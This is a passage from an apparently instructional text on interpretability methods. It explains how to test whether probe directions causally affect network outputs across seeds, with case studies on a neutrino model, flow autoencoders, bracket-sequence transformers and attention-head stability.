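The earlier verdict table covers only recurrence, so a "canonical direction" could be in either column here.

### The intervention test

1. Choose the direction on one split of the data. Decide in advance which output should change, which way and by how much.
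2. On new inputs, change only the score on the direction. A shift adds t·v to the activation h. A swap replaces the input's score with that of another input, the donor: h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h)v.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure the chosen output, along with outputs that should stay the same.
4. Repeat the change along random directions, matching both the size of the change and the variance of the scores.
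5. Repeat the whole test in every replicate, and report each network's result.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the score is 2. Replacing it with a donor's score of 5 adds 3v to h, giving (3.8, 3.4). Swaps use only scores that occur in real data, whereas a large shift can push activations far outside their normal range.

Variance matters in step 4 because setting a score to its average changes the activations more when the score varies more. A random direction often has much more variance than a probe direction, so removing it may do more damage even if the network uses neither. To match the variance, one can draw random directions from the span of principal components whose variance is close to that of the tested direction.

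One random control isn't enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads from the language model Pythia 1B as a control. The original random set gave a score of 36.05%, but eight more sets averaged 8%. No consistent reason was found for the difference.

There are two ways to do step 5. One is to choose a direction separately in each replicate using the same rule, which tests whether the rule reliably finds a direction that works. The other is to use an alignment to map one network's vector into the others, which tests whether they share that vector, but alignment error can make this test fail.

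Comparing how shifts along each seed's direction affect the output is more informative than comparing the directions alone. The output has the same meaning in every replicate, so these effects can be compared without alignment. Nearly parallel directions can have very different effects. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95. If an output is 10 times the second hidden unit, a shift of length one along the first direction doesn't change the output, while the same shift along the second changes it by 3.1.

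A successful intervention doesn't prove the claimed mechanism, because it can produce the intended output through the wrong pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies these false successes. In a GPT-2 experiment from the paper, rerunning the same code with the same seed on a different graphics processor changed the number of false successes. Same-seed reruns are therefore a useful control when measuring the effects of interventions, as well as when comparing vectors.

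### Refits on a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied most of this test to PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from the IceCube neutrino detector. PolarBERT summarises each event as 256 numbers. A small output network, the direction head, uses only those numbers to estimate where the neutrino came from.

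The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 1,024 columns on the summaries, using four autoencoder seeds. All four were fitted to the same PolarBERT network, so comparing them can't show what would survive retraining PolarBERT. The researchers set aside separate groups from a million events for training the autoencoders, finding features, confirming them and testing their effects. They fixed the decision rules before each evaluation.

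One feature, "bright-clean", responds to events with plenty of light and few unreliable pulses, and it separated these from dim events dominated by unreliable pulses with an AUROC of 0.91. An "auxiliary" feature responds to the unreliable pulses, and a "brightness-support" feature rises on average with the amount of light. The researchers removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the direction head's error. They also trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the size of that error. A dash means that the autoencoder had no such feature.

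| Feature | Change in direction error, by autoencoder seed | Change in predicted log error, by autoencoder seed |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean | +0.034°, +0.029°, −0.039°, −0.011° | +0.310, +0.193, +0.295, +0.612 |
| Auxiliary | +0.004°, +0.004°, –, −0.026° | −0.059, −0.011, –, −0.015 |
| Brightness-support | +13.5°, +14.8°, +11.6°, +14.6° | Rises or falls steadily with the feature in three of four seeds |

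For comparison, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by 56.4°. The direction head therefore makes almost no use of the bright-clean or auxiliary features, and this holds for every autoencoder that has them. But the second head does use the bright-clean feature. A claim that the network uses a direction therefore needs to name the output, because a direction that matters for one output may not be used by another.

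The brightness-support result replicates well, but it doesn't show that the direction head measures brightness. The error increased whether the researchers raised or lowered the feature from its natural value, and the feature barely distinguished bright events from dim ones. Part of the feature's effect may come from how much of the summary it carries. It is active on about 41% of events, and the usual controls excluded features active on more than 30%. Removing random directions with the same variance would give a fairer comparison.

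### A preregistered test on replicate networks

Modgil did retrain the networks in the last experiment, and set the rules for judging them before opening the test data. Each network encodes a two-dimensional flow and reconstructs it. One part of the encoder produces eight numbers, called the dial code, which adjust every stage of the reconstruction. The other part receives the flow rescaled to a fixed strength, with its spectral shape randomly distorted. The dial code is therefore the network's only source for the flow's overall strength and its more reliable source for the flow's spectral shape.

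Modgil found two directions in the dial code without using labels. One, the loudness dial, scales the whole flow up or down. The other, the shape dial, moves energy between large and small swirls. The loudness direction is the one whose effect is closest to pure rescaling. Under the main rule, the shape direction is the one with the most variance among those that leave loudness unchanged. Under a secondary rule, it is the second principal component (PC2) of the dial code.

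A direction counted as a shape dial if at least 70% of its measured effect was on shape rather than loudness, the effect was strong and steady, and the resulting flows were realistic, without visible artefacts. The experiment included five main networks, three controls trained without the distortion, and three untrained networks. The design would pass if at least four of the five main networks had both dials on two sealed test sets, which Modgil opened only once. Three networks would count as partial support.

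All five main networks had a loudness dial, but only three had a shape dial under the main rule, so the verdict was "partially supported". PC2 also worked in three of the five networks, but not the same three. The table gives the cosines between the two rules' directions within each network.

| Main network | Absolute cosine between the two directions | Main shape rule | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 100 | 0.99 | Passed | Passed |
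| Seed 101 | 0.95 | Passed | Failed |
| Seed 102 | 0.35 | Failed | Passed |
| Seed 103 | 0.87 | Passed | Failed |
| Seed 104 | 0.96 | Failed | Passed |

In seed 101, one direction is only about 18° from PC2 (a cosine of 0.95), but on the larger test set 98% of its effect was on shape, compared with 63% for PC2. The cosine alone would not have revealed this difference. The result for seed 104 is less striking because its direction narrowly missed a single realism criterion on one test set.

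All the controls trained without distortion had a loudness dial but no shape dial. The untrained networks had neither. These results are good evidence that the shape dial depends on the training design. The loudness dial is less surprising, because the network has no other source for the flow's strength under this design.

Afterwards, Modgil investigated the failures using only exploration data, labelled the analysis post hoc and left the verdict unchanged. In seed 102, the main rule had chosen a direction with less than half the spread of PC2. If success under either rule counted, every main network would have a shape dial and no control would. The design would then look completely reliable, but each network would have had two chances to pass, and Modgil gives this result no weight in the verdict. A new rule designed after the failures found no shape dial in any of the 11 networks, which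 shows that a plausible explanation of the failures may be of little help in designing a better rule.

An earlier experiment in the same project shows why the final test needs fresh seeds. Modgil predicted that a regulariser would lower a correlation by at least 0.20. On the same test data, the correlation fell by 0.262 in the networks used to develop the hypothesis and by 0.149 in new networks.

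Careful preregistration can't make up for testing few networks. With successes in three of five networks, the 95% interval for the success rate is 15–95%, and with eight of ten it is still 44–97%.

### Readable but unused in bracket sequences

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task with a known solution. The transformers have two layers, numbered 0 and 1, with one attention head each. They learn sequences of nested brackets of 20 types, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

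A probe's estimate of depth, the number of open brackets, had a correlation of 0.67 with the true value. But removing the probe direction from the residual stream didn't reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. When the researchers stopped layer 1 from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked attention to a random position.

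They also removed subspaces that a probe had used to estimate the distance between brackets in the nesting structure and compared them with random subspaces of the same dimension.

| Dimensions removed, out of 64 | Drop in accuracy, probe subspace | Drop in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The random subspaces did more damage, but they may have contained more variance. A depth probe restricted to the ten leading PCs explained only 8% of the variance in depth, compared with 44% for the full probe, so the depth information is mostly in lower-variance directions. The same may be true of distance. If so, the result could resemble that for the unregularised probes described earlier, which predicted well but hardly affected the output, although ridge probes for the same variables did affect it. Testing random subspaces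 with matched variance would help to settle this. The distance probe was also weak, with an R² of −0.17 on ordinary test data, so it is poor evidence that the network encodes distance.

Where the directions are removed also matters. The researchers fitted the probes to the output of the last layer. Removing the directions there would be too late to affect attention, which has already found the matching bracket. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that layer 1 uses to compute attention, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that the directions help find the bracket. However, they report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the drop may come from removing any eight or more dimensions.

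Another seed reached similar accuracy with a different circuit, in which layer 0 did the specialised matching instead of layer 1. Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference among four networks they trained to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also routed the information partly through layer 0, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked that attention in both layers.

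### When replicates use different algorithms

Two networks that solve a task differently may have features that don't align. Suppose one modular-addition network uses frequency 14 and another uses 35. For a sum s, their scores are cos(2π·14s/113) and cos(2π·35s/113). The average product of these scores over all 113 values of s is zero, and it remains zero if sines replace either or both cosines. The cross-covariance between the two networks' scores is therefore zero, so every Procrustes rotation fits equally well and a linear regression from one network's scores to the other's explains none of the variance.

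Yet both features contain the same information. Multiplying the first network's angle by 59 gives the second network's angle, because 14 × 59 leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 113. This map isn't linear in the activations, so a low alignment score shows that the directions don't correspond, but it doesn't show that one network lacks information the other has.

Averages over seeds can hide differences in which layer the networks use. Suppose blocking attention in layer 1 lowers accuracy by 0.97 in six networks and has no effect in four others, which use layer 0. The mean drop of 0.58 doesn't describe any of the ten. A better analysis tests each layer in each network, groups the networks by the layer where the intervention lowers accuracy, and then checks whether directions recur within each group. Because these groups are chosen after seeing the results, they need to be confirmed on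 new seeds.

Researchers seldom look for these splits. According to *Position* (2026), we typically don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 Small exists in another seed. The paper cites a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, in which the layers of the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses varied between seeds. A mechanism that seems to be missing from a seed may also just form later in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reduces this risk by examining nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 training checkpoints. In the bracket study, the extra seeds for the basic task trained for 150,000 steps, while the original networks trained for 500,000. However, the unusual seed had already reached similar accuracy.

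Researchers can find out when replicates split by starting several runs from one checkpoint and varying only the later randomness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls these forked runs. If forks from an early checkpoint reach different circuits but forks from a later one don't, the circuit became fixed between those two checkpoints.

Testing the comparison method on networks known to differ is also useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) learns several readable programs for one task, checks that they differ, and trains other transformers to implement them. A method that finds no difference between these networks would probably also miss a difference that arose naturally.

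### Unstable heads and a steadier residual stream

Larger transformers may differ in how they move information while representing it similarly. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 replicates of most of their 26 architectures and five of each GPT-2-small version. For each attention head, they measured how strongly every token attends to every other, then found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each replicate. They defined a head's stability as its average cosine similarity to these best matches.

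In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay differently, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in performance. This fits the earlier argument that penalising large weights leaves replicates less room to differ.

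The contrast between heads and the residual stream is only suggestive, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. Attention values are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads partly agree. This agreement should be greatest on short prompts, and stability did fall sharply as prompts got longer. For the residual stream, Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other. A few high-variance directions can dominate this score, so a high CKA doesn't show that any particular probe or dictionary direction recurs.

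A head with low stability can still be important. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that the unstable ones tended to matter more in deeper layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. A direction in the residual stream could therefore recur and have the same effect on the output even if different heads write to it in each replicate. Intervening on the stream would test the direction's effect, and removing heads would show which ones produce it in each network.
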